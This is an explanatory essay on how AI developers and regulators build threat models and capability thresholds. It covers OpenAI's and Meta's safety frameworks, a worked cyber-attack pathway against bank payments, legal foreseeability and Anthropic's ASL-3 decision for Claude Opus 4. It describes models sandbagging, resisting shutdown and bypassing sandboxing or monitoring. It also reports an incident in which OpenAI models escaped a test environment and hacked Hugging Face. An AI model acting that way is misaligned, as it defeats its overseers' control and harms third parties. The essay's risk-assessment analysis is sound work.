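# Credible routes to dangerous AI capabilities in threat models and risk assessment

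## What a threat model is and what makes a route credible

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers and the public bodies that oversee them try to work out in advance whether a system could contribute to severe harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or the failure of infrastructure that millions of people depend on. An assessor usually starts with test results and a feared outcome, and has to judge whether the results make that outcome a risk to act on. The usual tool is a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, under which conditions and with what result.

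British bank supervisors faced the problem in 2026, when the feared outcome was a cyber attack that destabilises the financial system. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, summarises test results from the UK government's AI Security Institute. On the hardest of 95 small hacking exercises, Anthropic's model Mythos succeeded 68.6% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 71.4%. Both also took over a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps, in some of their ten attempts. In July, Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to a parliamentary committee that success in simulations does not, on its own, show that the models could reliably attack well-defended real targets. He added that nobody could assume the remaining limits would last.

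### The basic terms

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do, or help a person do, that could contribute to severe harm. "Can do" needs a precise definition, because a model that fails a task today may pass it tomorrow with a better prompt or an extra software tool. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly defines capability as what a system does under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and ample resources, and uses "propensity" for what it tends to do in ordinary deployment. Propensity matters less when a criminal is using the model, since the criminal supplies the motive and only has to get past the model's refusals. It is essential to threat models in which the AI system acts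 against its own operators.

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires more safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine. Under OpenAI's policy at the time, a model reached the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gave novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also defines thresholds by comparison with existing tools. Both companies are trying to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it.

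A pathway, or route, is one sequence of steps from a capability to a harm. A condition is something a step needs to succeed, such as money, skill, access or a failed safeguard. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend that a scenario include the initiating hazard or threat, the preconditions, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where barriers may hold or fail, and the final harm.

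Published threat models are often less detailed than that. METR describes them as "plausible pathways" to catastrophic harm, but its company-by-company table of threat models consists largely of headings such as "Cybersecurity" and "Biological Threats". Meta's policy goes further and describes specific threat scenarios. In a passage that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, Meta explains that each scenario covers an essential part of the pathway to catastrophe, but that the full pathway involves many elements outside the model.

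### Three questions that are easy to run together

An assessor who asks whether a model is dangerous may be asking any of these:

1. Is the capability present? That is, can someone draw it from the existing system with realistic effort?
2. Is it reachable? If nobody has shown it yet, could someone obtain it within the period the assessment covers?
3. Does a pathway lead from it to severe harm?

Much apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the UK finance ministry and the Financial Conduct Authority said in a joint statement that the cyber capabilities of current models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" (Insurance Journal, *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That statement is about whether the capabilities are present. Bailey's caution in July about simulated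 tests is mostly about whether a strong test score carries over to an attack on a defended bank, so the Bank had not obviously changed its mind. His warning that the limits may not last is about what is reachable.

Testing most directly addresses whether a model has a capability. The result depends on the setting and on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, software or further training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues call the resources and opportunities for action available to a system its "affordances". For example, a model with no internet connection cannot browse the web, however skilled it is, and an operator who connects it changes what it can do without retraining it.

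Reachability is a forecast, so it must specify a time period. A capability may be out of reach for an assessment that covers three months but well within reach for one that covers two years. Sharkey and colleagues use the word differently, calling a capability reachable if the system could get to it from its current situation. In their example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but with web access it could find a calculator. Under the definitions above, that capability is already present because it takes very little effort to bring out.

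The pathway question comes last in the list, but it often has to be settled first because testers need to know what to test for. Google DeepMind's policy, as excerpted by METR, sets thresholds by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to follow them. For loss of human control, however, *The Loss of Control Playbook* finds no clear consensus on which capabilities and propensities an AI system would need to cause it, or at what level they would become dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. The core assumptions they list include that the threat modelling is comprehensive, that the test tasks are valid proxies for the real ones, and that the elicitation was adequate. A low score on a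 hacking test is reassuring only to the extent that all of these assumptions hold.

### A worked example: crashing a payment system

The claim "AI could crash a payment system" is too vague to assess because it doesn't specify who would do it, what they would need, or what counts as a crash. *The making of a cyber crash* (Ros, 2020), a paper for the European Systemic Risk Board, provides a basic structure for specifying such details. It divides a financial cyber crisis into the context in which an incident arises, the initial shock, the amplification of that shock through the system, and the systemic event, which is the point at which the system can no longer absorb the shock. For deliberate attacks, it divides the threat into capability, intent and opportunity.

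Suppose the actor is a criminal group seeking a ransom, with a few competent programmers and enough money to run a strong model. It targets a supplier whose software several banks use to process payments. The harm is an outage long enough to make people lose confidence in the banks.

| Step | Condition | Test or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The group gets the use of a capable model | Access controls fail, or a freely downloadable model is good enough | Testers can probe the safeguards; how soon such models spread is a judgement |
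| 2. The model finds a usable flaw in the supplier's software | A flaw exists and the supplier has not fixed it | Testable, with the supplier's consent |
| 3. The group gets into the live network and stays unnoticed | The model works reliably and covertly against active defenders | Partly testable in simulations and authorised exercises; the carry-over to a live network is a judgement |
| 4. Payments stop at several banks | The banks share the supplier and have no ready substitute | Largely checkable, by mapping who depends on whom |
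| 5. The banks fail to restore service in time | Backups and stand-in arrangements fail or come too late | Drills test recovery; behaviour in a real crisis is a judgement |
| 6. The outage becomes a systemic event | Confidence fails, or financial losses spread between institutions | Mostly judgement, informed by past incidents |

The Security Institute's results are relevant to steps 2 and 3 but not to any later step, and they are incomplete even for step 3. In July 2026, Bailey cited other evidence that the most advanced models still struggled to operate "reliably, persistently and covertly" in more demanding real-world conditions.

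On step 1, he noted that developers were restricting the most powerful versions to trusted partners, but that guardrails are not universally reliable and experts expected the capability to spread to models anyone can download. Money is a weak barrier, since Aldasoro and colleagues put a full attack chain at roughly $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos and as little as $50 to $100 on cheaper models. But those are prices for running an attack, and a low price doesn't help an attacker whose model cannot complete step 3.

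Step 5 has a numerical benchmark, the two-hour recovery objective that international standards set for financial market infrastructure. Ros traces this objective to an American paper written after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A firm can rehearse its recovery to find out whether it meets the objective. Ros doubts that one fixed figure is the right measure, since two hours matter more at some times of the day or month than at others.

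Step 6 is the weakest. Ros finds that operational failures spreading from firm to firm can have system-wide effects, but that on current evidence a systemic event also requires a loss of confidence or financial contagion. He thinks such an event is conceivable, but only if amplifying factors align and effective system-wide defences are lacking. He also concedes that measuring impact is still mainly a matter of judgement. Testing an AI model will not settle any of these questions. An assessor concerned with a lesser harm, such as a two-day outage at three banks, could drop step 6, and step 3 would then probably be the weakest. Which evidence matters most therefore depends on the harm being assessed, and a vague term like "crash" leaves that harm unspecified.

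### Threat modelling and risk modelling

Payments could also fail without an attacker. In the scenario Bailey describes, people use AI tools to make systems safer and uncover many more software flaws. Firms and their suppliers then have to patch much faster and more often, which raises the risk of errors, outages and disruption across connected systems.

Some authors avoid the term "threat modelling". Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. He quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose drafters chose "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Touzet and colleagues treat threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that usually involves an adversary. *Risk thresholds for frontier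 AI* (2024), however, treats "risk models" and "threat models" as synonyms. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also used "threat" broadly in June 2026, when it published a "threat map" of pathways from automated AI research to loss of control, where the danger need not come from an outside attacker.

A second, related difference concerns quantification. Touzet and colleagues divide risk modelling into building the scenario and estimating its likelihood and severity, while Chin observes that definitions in the AI field put less emphasis on numbers. The simplest approach is to treat the two differences separately. A threat model can have any cause, hostile or not, and it becomes a risk model when its steps carry estimates of likelihood and size of harm. In either usage, a capability score is only an input. Touzet and colleagues insist that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks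 themselves, and the payment example supports this, since four of its six steps depend mainly on something other than the model's hacking ability.

### From possible to demonstrated

People can mean different things when they call an outcome "possible". An outcome is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, which excludes almost nothing. It is physically possible if no law of nature forbids it, and no law of nature forbids a program that empties every bank account on Earth in one afternoon. Such an outcome remains a mere possibility until someone offers a mechanism or some evidence for it.

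A route becomes plausible when someone can state a mechanism for it, such as the six steps for the payment system. It is probable, in the ordinary sense, when the evidence makes it more likely than not. Assessors of rare disasters usually work with likelihoods far below one half, which can still be worth acting on when the harm is large. A route is demonstrated when it has happened, or when someone has brought it about under conditions close to the real ones.

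The steps of one pathway can rank differently on this scale. Organisations have already used AI models to find large numbers of weaknesses in existing software. On the evidence in Bailey's letter, the takeover of a company network has been shown only in simulation. The full route to a collapse of confidence in the banks is only plausible. A pathway ranks no higher than its lowest-ranked step, and may well rank lower because all the steps have to succeed together.

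"Plausible" means different things in different fields. Bank supervisors expect firms to prepare for "severe but plausible" scenarios, and Ros applies the phrase to the circumstances of actual cyber incidents with near-systemic consequences, so plausibility in this sense rests on much more than a stated mechanism.

### Where to draw the line

Assessors hold at least five views about what makes a route "credible". Some require a specific causal pathway from the capability to severe harm before they treat the capability as a risk. Others count a dangerous capability until the developer can rule it out by showing, with stated confidence, that the model is below the threshold. A more precautionary group would also count routes that nobody has listed, including some that are merely possible. Another group wants to replace the yes-or-no verdict with probabilities. Others would count only demonstrated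 harm beyond what people could do without the model.

The right standard may also depend on what the assessor is deciding. Investigating a route takes little effort, so a mechanism alone can justify it. Under Meta's policy, signs that a model could uniquely enable a threat scenario lead to further threat modelling to find out whether other barriers to the catastrophe remain.

In the version of OpenAI's policy that METR compared, the safeguards a model needed depended on its capability level. A model at the "High" level needed sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level, where it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, also needed them during development.

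Halting deployment or development sacrifices more than any other response. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. A developer that halts because of a weak argument gives up whatever good the model would have done, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that thresholds set without regard to likelihood can be too restrictive, because malicious actors may lack access or society may strengthen its defences. But a developer that waits until catastrophic harm has been demonstrated will act too late to prevent it.

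The Bank of England acted on a plausible route without waiting for a demonstrated attack. Its Financial Policy Committee worked through three indicative scenarios, supervisors pressed firms to fix flaws and recover faster, and the Bank began to consider whether critical services need a stand-in facility to provide a minimum level of service. Most of this work would be useful in an outage from any cause. The same six-step route would make a much weaker case for withdrawing a model that defenders are using to find and fix their own flaws.

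## The view that a specific causal pathway must be identified

This view holds that a capability counts as a risk to manage only once someone can describe, step by step, how it would lead to severe harm. The pathway need not be likely or have a precedent. Several of the largest AI developers have written a version of this requirement into their safety policies. Legislators and courts use a looser version when they ask whether a harm was foreseeable.

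### OpenAI's five criteria

The most explicit version is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy by which the company decides which capabilities to measure and which safeguards a model needs. Under version 2, which dates from April 2025, a capability becomes a "Tracked Category" only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables.
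- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the threat model ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could already bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor using older tools, such as those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

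Only the first criterion mentions a pathway, but the others depend on it. Nobody can judge whether a harm is severe or new, or whether a test tracks it, without first specifying the harm and the model's part in it. "Plausible" is a fairly weak standard, because OpenAI does not ask for a probability or for evidence that each step would work. It adds in a footnote that even harms that have never occurred may call for significant safeguards.

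Three areas met the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a system's ability to speed up AI research, including work on itself). For each, OpenAI maintains a threat model and sets capability thresholds with matching safeguards.

Five other areas became "Research Categories", which could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all the criteria. They are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and adaptation, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI places a capability in this group either because the area needs more threat modelling before anyone can measure it rigorously, or because the capability causes no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks.

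The first version of OpenAI's framework had a single category called "model autonomy", which OpenAI later split into three. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as those needed for a serious cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together amount to severe harm, all without using a capability that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. OpenAI judged that the threat models for these two were not mature enough for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories receive. It made the third, self-improvement, a Tracked Category and considered it a distinct risk with its own tests.

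The existence of a pathway doesn't obviously explain this result. The definition of autonomous replication, which OpenAI left in the Research group, already reads like a sequence of steps. For self-improvement, OpenAI describes a rapid acceleration in capabilities whose harmful consequences are "hard-to-predict", and the associated risk is that human oversight can no longer keep up. The end of that pathway is vaguer than the end of the one for autonomous replication. But self-improvement does have something to measure. One version of its Critical threshold is a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

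Nuclear weapons are a similar case. A nuclear explosion would clearly cause mass death, but OpenAI notes that outsiders cannot fully study the problem because much of the relevant information is classified and physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, are high. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, describes the Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". OpenAI seems to have sorted risks at least as much by how measurable they are as by how plausible they are.

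OpenAI has since decided that the framework no longer fits. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing Critical threshold to the company's newest model. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned work on a framework for structured safety arguments before large training runs. No third version of the Preparedness Framework appears to have come out by mid-November 2026, so version 2 remains the one to examine.

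### How developers build a pathway

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two starting points for tracing a pathway. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyber attack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might enable it, or they can start from what a model can do and project how people could misuse it. The Forum recommends combining the two. Analysts then narrow the scenario with forecasts, expert surveys, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies, until they can specify the adversary, the tasks, the model capabilities involved and the other tools the adversary would need.

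Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of the company's policy, analysts mainly work backwards from the harm. They define catastrophic outcomes in three areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. For each outcome, they describe threat scenarios that might be enough to produce it, distinguishing state from non-state actors and skilled from unskilled ones. They then identify the capabilities that would enable each scenario.

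Meta identifies new scenarios in workshops with experts. For some kinds of risk, Meta says the workshops must include government officials, who have knowledge that nobody else has. If a workshop produces a new outcome or scenario, Meta designs a new assessment to test for it. During development, staff monitor the enabling capabilities and use them as triggers for closer testing. Once a model reaches a certain level of coding ability, for example, Meta would typically evaluate whether it presents a cybersecurity risk.

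In the earlier payment example, the method would start from the loss of confidence in the banks and work back to the capabilities that would enable it, such as finding unknown flaws in the supplier's code and staying undetected inside its network. A sharp improvement in either capability would prompt a fuller assessment, even if no tester had yet seen the model attack a system like a bank's.

The Forum asks for a "credible pathway to extreme harm" and stresses that an unlikely risk can still be credible, since some harms are large enough to justify including low-probability scenarios. It also acknowledges that developers have limited evidence about these pathways and no historical record like that of older industries. They must allow for realistic advances in capability without becoming "overly speculative". The Forum's definition gives no rule for distinguishing realistic advances from overly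 speculative ones, so the judgment depends heavily on who attends the workshop.

Companies using much the same method have reached different answers. Meta includes loss of control among the areas for which it defines catastrophic outcomes. OpenAI left most of the autonomy capabilities that underlie loss of control in the Research group, even though its five criteria drew partly on an earlier version of Meta's policy. The Forum names advanced autonomous behaviour as an area of emerging consensus, but describes the threats as entirely novel and says there are no established methods for assessing them.

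### What a pathway is good for

The best practical argument for requiring a specific pathway is that testers need one to know what to test. OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Its tests measure whether a model can supply critical information at each stage, including help with troubleshooting laboratory processes, and whether it can use tools to order ingredients online. A high score on a general biology exam would not show which of these stages the model makes easier.

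Choosing safeguards also requires identifying a specific causal pathway, because an assessor who knows only that a model is "dangerous" has no basis for choosing between them. When OpenAI plans a release, it identifies the plausible ways severe harm could occur, chooses safeguards for each, and decides how well they must work and how to measure whether they do. Blocking accounts may stop a malicious customer, but it does nothing about a model that causes harm on its own initiative inside the company, where restricted permissions and close oversight matter more.

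A stated pathway also lets critics challenge specific steps. A virologist can object that step three would fail in a real laboratory, and the developer can run an experiment to find out. A general warning of catastrophe offers no steps to test. People can imagine some disaster for almost any model, so a policy that accepted imagination alone would leave the developer unable to decide which models to hold back.

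This is a strong case for writing pathways down, but a weaker one for ignoring risks that have no identified pathway. A fire service learns a lot from studying how kitchen fires start, but it doesn't conclude that a building with unfamiliar wiring is safe.

### Thresholds on outcomes and thresholds on capabilities

Meta and OpenAI both use threat models, but they define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's thresholds describe what the model can do. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably hardened targets. Meta's thresholds depend on how much the model would contribute to carrying out a threat scenario that could be enough to cause a catastrophic outcome.

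If a model could break into moderately defended company networks without help, OpenAI would require High-level safeguards whether or not banks had good backup systems. Meta's assessors could in principle give the same model a lower rating if they were confident that it would add little to any of their scenarios.

An outcome threshold is closer to the harm people care about, but it rests on judgements about attackers, victims and defences, which go out of date when the world changes. The rating is also only as good as the list of scenarios behind it. A capability threshold is easier to check, but it sometimes requires precautions even when a later step on the route to harm is blocked. It can also miss a harm that comes from combining several modest abilities, none of which is near its threshold.

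The contrast is less sharp in practice, because OpenAI derives its capability thresholds from threat models and Meta uses enabling capabilities as early warnings. The Forum describes a common structure with two thresholds in sequence, where crossing a capability level leads to a decision about whether the model, with its safeguards, is acceptable to train or deploy. Meta also now requires a weaker link between the model and the scenario. In the first version of its policy, the test for the top threshold was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. The current test is whether it would "substantially contribute" to one, which also covers a model that makes an attack much easier for people who could already carry it out another way.

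### Foreseeability in law

Legislators have generally avoided the word "pathway". The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, including those from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

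Neither statute defines "foreseeable". Judged by numerical thresholds alone, however, SB 53 covers more incidents than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An incident that killed 200 people would far exceed SB 53's threshold but fall well short of the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's framework.

Foreseeability also usually requires less than a specific pathway. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that severely burned him. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords found for the boy because burns from a lamp were a foreseeable kind of harm. It is untested whether courts would read the AI statutes the same way, but if they did, a developer could not excuse itself merely by showing that it had never written down the exact sequence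 of events.

A dispute over foreseeability is already before the Californian courts. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The state's attorney general sued in November, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices, which are older legal grounds than SB 53, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

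OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had drawn a different lesson in August, saying that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". Yet the company had described this general kind of event fifteen months before it happened, and had come close to naming the pathway. In the cybersecurity section of the 2025 framework, it warned that capable and autonomous models might bypass sandboxing or monitoring and so compromise its ability to manage all other risks. A court will have to decide what OpenAI should have done about that.

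American environmental law has dealt with remote catastrophes for longer. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued regulations for cases in which an agency lacked important information and could not reasonably obtain it. The agency had to write a "worst case analysis" and indicate how likely the worst case was. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court applied the rule to a planned oil port at Galveston, Texas, and required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo.

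The Council came to think that the rule encouraged endless speculation, and replaced it in 1986. Agencies still had to consider catastrophic impacts of low probability, but their analysis needed support from "credible scientific evidence", could not rest on "pure conjecture", and had to stay within a "rule of reason". They also had to disclose what information was missing and explain why it mattered.

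The Supreme Court upheld the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. A lower court had ordered the Forest Service to do a worst case analysis of the resort's effect on a herd of mule deer. The justices held that the Act itself had never required such an analysis and that the Council's new rule deserved deference. They accepted the Council's reasoning that the old approach could distort decisions by giving too much weight to highly speculative harms.

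The 1986 rule is no longer a common standard, because the Council withdrew its regulations under the Act in 2025. Agencies now set their own procedures, but the statute, as Congress amended it in 2023, still requires them to cover "reasonably foreseeable" environmental effects.

Applied to AI, the rule would be stricter than OpenAI's plausibility criterion, because it required evidence for the analysis as well as a describable pathway. An agency that found a credible route to disaster only had to discuss it publicly, and could still approve the project. Even for this modest requirement, the Council thought that pure conjecture was not enough. The rule offers no guidance for a decision as consequential as halting a model.

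### Acting on a mechanism without a probability

The philosopher Henry Shue calls for more than disclosure in "Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities" (2010), an essay about climate change. He argues that people should sometimes act against a danger without waiting for anyone to calculate its probability, and that they should disregard its probability beyond a minimal level of likelihood. These cases have three features. The possible losses are massive. Their likelihood is significant, even if nobody can put a number on it, because the mechanism behind them is well understood and the conditions for it are accumulating. The costs of prevention are not excessive, given the size of the possible losses and the other important demands on people's resources.

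The second feature, a well-understood mechanism whose conditions are accumulating, matters most. Understanding the mechanism rules out fantasies, for which someone can always invent a huge loss, and checking that its conditions are accumulating rules out dangers that are possible in principle but show no sign of approaching. In the climate case, physicists understand how greenhouse gases trap heat, and anyone can check that their concentration is rising. These facts don't give a precise probability for the worst outcomes, but together they give a reason to act now.

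Some AI pathways fit this description better than others. Security specialists understand how an attacker turns an unpatched flaw into control of a network, and they can observe the relevant conditions: models get better at finding flaws, running them gets cheaper, and more people can use them. How an AI system would permanently escape human control is much more disputed, so Shue's argument lends less support to drastic action there, at least until researchers understand the mechanism better. His third feature also distinguishes the two cases, since faster patching costs far less than halting a model's development.

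One can object that "significant" likelihood is itself a vague probability judgement. That seems correct, and Shue does keep a minimum threshold. But a more limited version of his point still holds, which is that an assessor can sometimes tell that a danger exceeds the threshold without being able to say by how much.

Shue's argument supports only part of the pathway requirement. He describes conditions under which people have enough reason to act, so a developer can cite him for taking a well-described pathway seriously. But he does not show that people may ignore a danger when its mechanism is unclear, which a developer would need to justify leaving a poorly described pathway off the list.

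### Risks that are hard to name or measure

The main objection to the requirement is that it excludes some serious risks before anyone assesses them. Zvi Mowshowitz raises this objection about persuasion in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 revision. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it judged that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It planned to handle them through its usage rules, investigations of misuse and support for legislation. Mowshowitz replies that under the first version of the framework, persuasion became critical when a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. He doubts that any society could cope with that, even with advance warning. He sees the whole purpose of such a framework as tracking risks long before they become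 problems.

He is right that OpenAI's explanation fits weak forms of persuasion better than the extreme form its earlier threshold described. But OpenAI relied on its definition of severity to exclude persuasion, and a risk that fails any one of its five criteria is excluded. A missing pathway was probably not the reason, since it is easy to describe how a system as persuasive as the one in that threshold could cause a disaster.

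Research Categories are OpenAI's partial remedy, and they keep attention on several awkward risks. OpenAI promises to develop the threat models, work on better tests and publish summaries where feasible. Some of its planned responses would also have practical effects. If a model already at the High level in a Tracked Category turns out to be capable of long-range autonomy, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. If a model may be sandbagging, assessors should work around it or use a conservative upper estimate of the model's abilities.

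OpenAI plans to respond to autonomous replication by making it a Tracked Category, but sets out neither a capability level that would trigger the move nor safeguards for the time before it. The company reviews the categories "periodically" and asks whether there is enough evidence to recommend a change, which leaves it the most discretion where the measurements are worst. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, but found the proposed safeguards inadequate and noted that OpenAI did not specify how much assurance they had to provide.

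The Hugging Face attack was an early test of this arrangement. OpenAI had named long-range autonomy as a risk, and its framework called for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of models at the High level in cybersecurity. It is unclear whether a test run counted as such use. Constantin reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because, in Pachocki's account, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The failure was therefore in judging whether the model had reached the point at which the named risk applied. A better list of categories would not have corrected that judgement, though a firm rule to monitor every highly capable model during testing might have made the error matter less.

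Persuasion returned to OpenAI's frameworks through a separate document. In May 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it meets its legal obligations, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its own approach to the most serious risks. The new document addresses the four kinds of systemic risk named in the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code's list thus brought in at least some risks that the five criteria had not.

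The return is incomplete, because OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it describes its approach as exploratory. It also calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those that concern self-improvement. It maintains that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing before release. That may well be true of influence campaigns, which depend heavily on who runs them and for what audience. It is less convincing for a model that could persuade almost anyone, since the model would already be in use by the time monitoring detected the effect.

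A risk can also be placed in either kind of category only if someone has thought of it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, argue that people cannot list in advance the routes open to a system much more intelligent than they are. Research Categories do not solve this problem, because they can include a risk whose pathway is only roughly outlined, but someone must still have outlined it.

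## The view that a capability counts until it can be ruled out

A developer that has described a pathway and set a threshold still has to decide what to do when its tests are inconclusive. On this view, the developer treats a model near the threshold as having crossed it, and applies the corresponding safeguards, unless it can show that the model is still below the threshold. The alternative is to leave the safeguards unchanged until there is proof that the model has crossed.

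The two rules can lead to different decisions when a trial is inconclusive. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of novices' success rate in some laboratory task, and a small trial suggests that the model multiplies their success rate by 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 2.4. A developer that waits for proof would not add safeguards, because the true figure could easily be below 2. A developer that has to rule the capability out would add them, because the figure could also be above 2. If a larger trial narrowed the interval to between 1.3 and 1.9, neither developer would add safeguards.

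Much of this view's appeal is that it gives developers a reason to test well. Small or careless trials produce wide confidence intervals, so a developer can delay safeguards by testing badly if they are required only once a capability is proven. When safeguards are required until the capability is ruled out, the only honest way to avoid them is to test better. Requiring an unnecessary safeguard is also a less serious mistake than omitting a necessary one, because a developer can later remove the safeguard, but nobody can reverse an epidemic.

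Environmental campaigners have long made a similar argument. Kyler (2026), in *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*, applies to AI a statement from the 1998 Wingspread Conference that the proponent of a potentially harmful activity, not the public, bears the burden of proof. The rule-out standard is narrower. It covers only capabilities that already have a threshold, and doubt leads to a specified set of safeguards, which may or may not include a halt.

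No set of tests could prove that a model is below a threshold, so the standard needs a stated level of confidence. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a figure for how confident it needed to be when it announced the decisions described below.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic was the first of the two to act on such doubt at a major release. Its policy at the time ranked safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. ASL-3 added much stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model without safeguards.

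The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed deployment in two cases. In the first, the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds that ASL-2 was appropriate. In the second, the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, and a follow-up assessment had confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. Neither case covers a model whose distance from the thresholds is unknown. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the higher standard also applies if the company has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

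When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3, but there were grounds for concern. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage of the model's system card (the release document on testing and risks) about "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* describes a TIME article reporting that evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons.

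As a result, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a small class of weapons-related information. They were meant to stop long, step-by-step assistance, not the retrieval of single facts that anyone can look up. The company also adopted more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, so that copying the model's weights would take long enough for staff to notice.

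Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began this work early, when its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3 but later models looked increasingly likely to. Without that preparation, doubt about Opus 4 would have caused a delay.

Anthropic did rule out the next level of capability for the same model, concluding that Opus 4 did not need protections beyond ASL-3. Anthropic's log of policy updates shows that two months earlier it had added a higher CBRN threshold, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Ruling out that much ability is easier than ruling out some help to a novice, so the two results are consistent.

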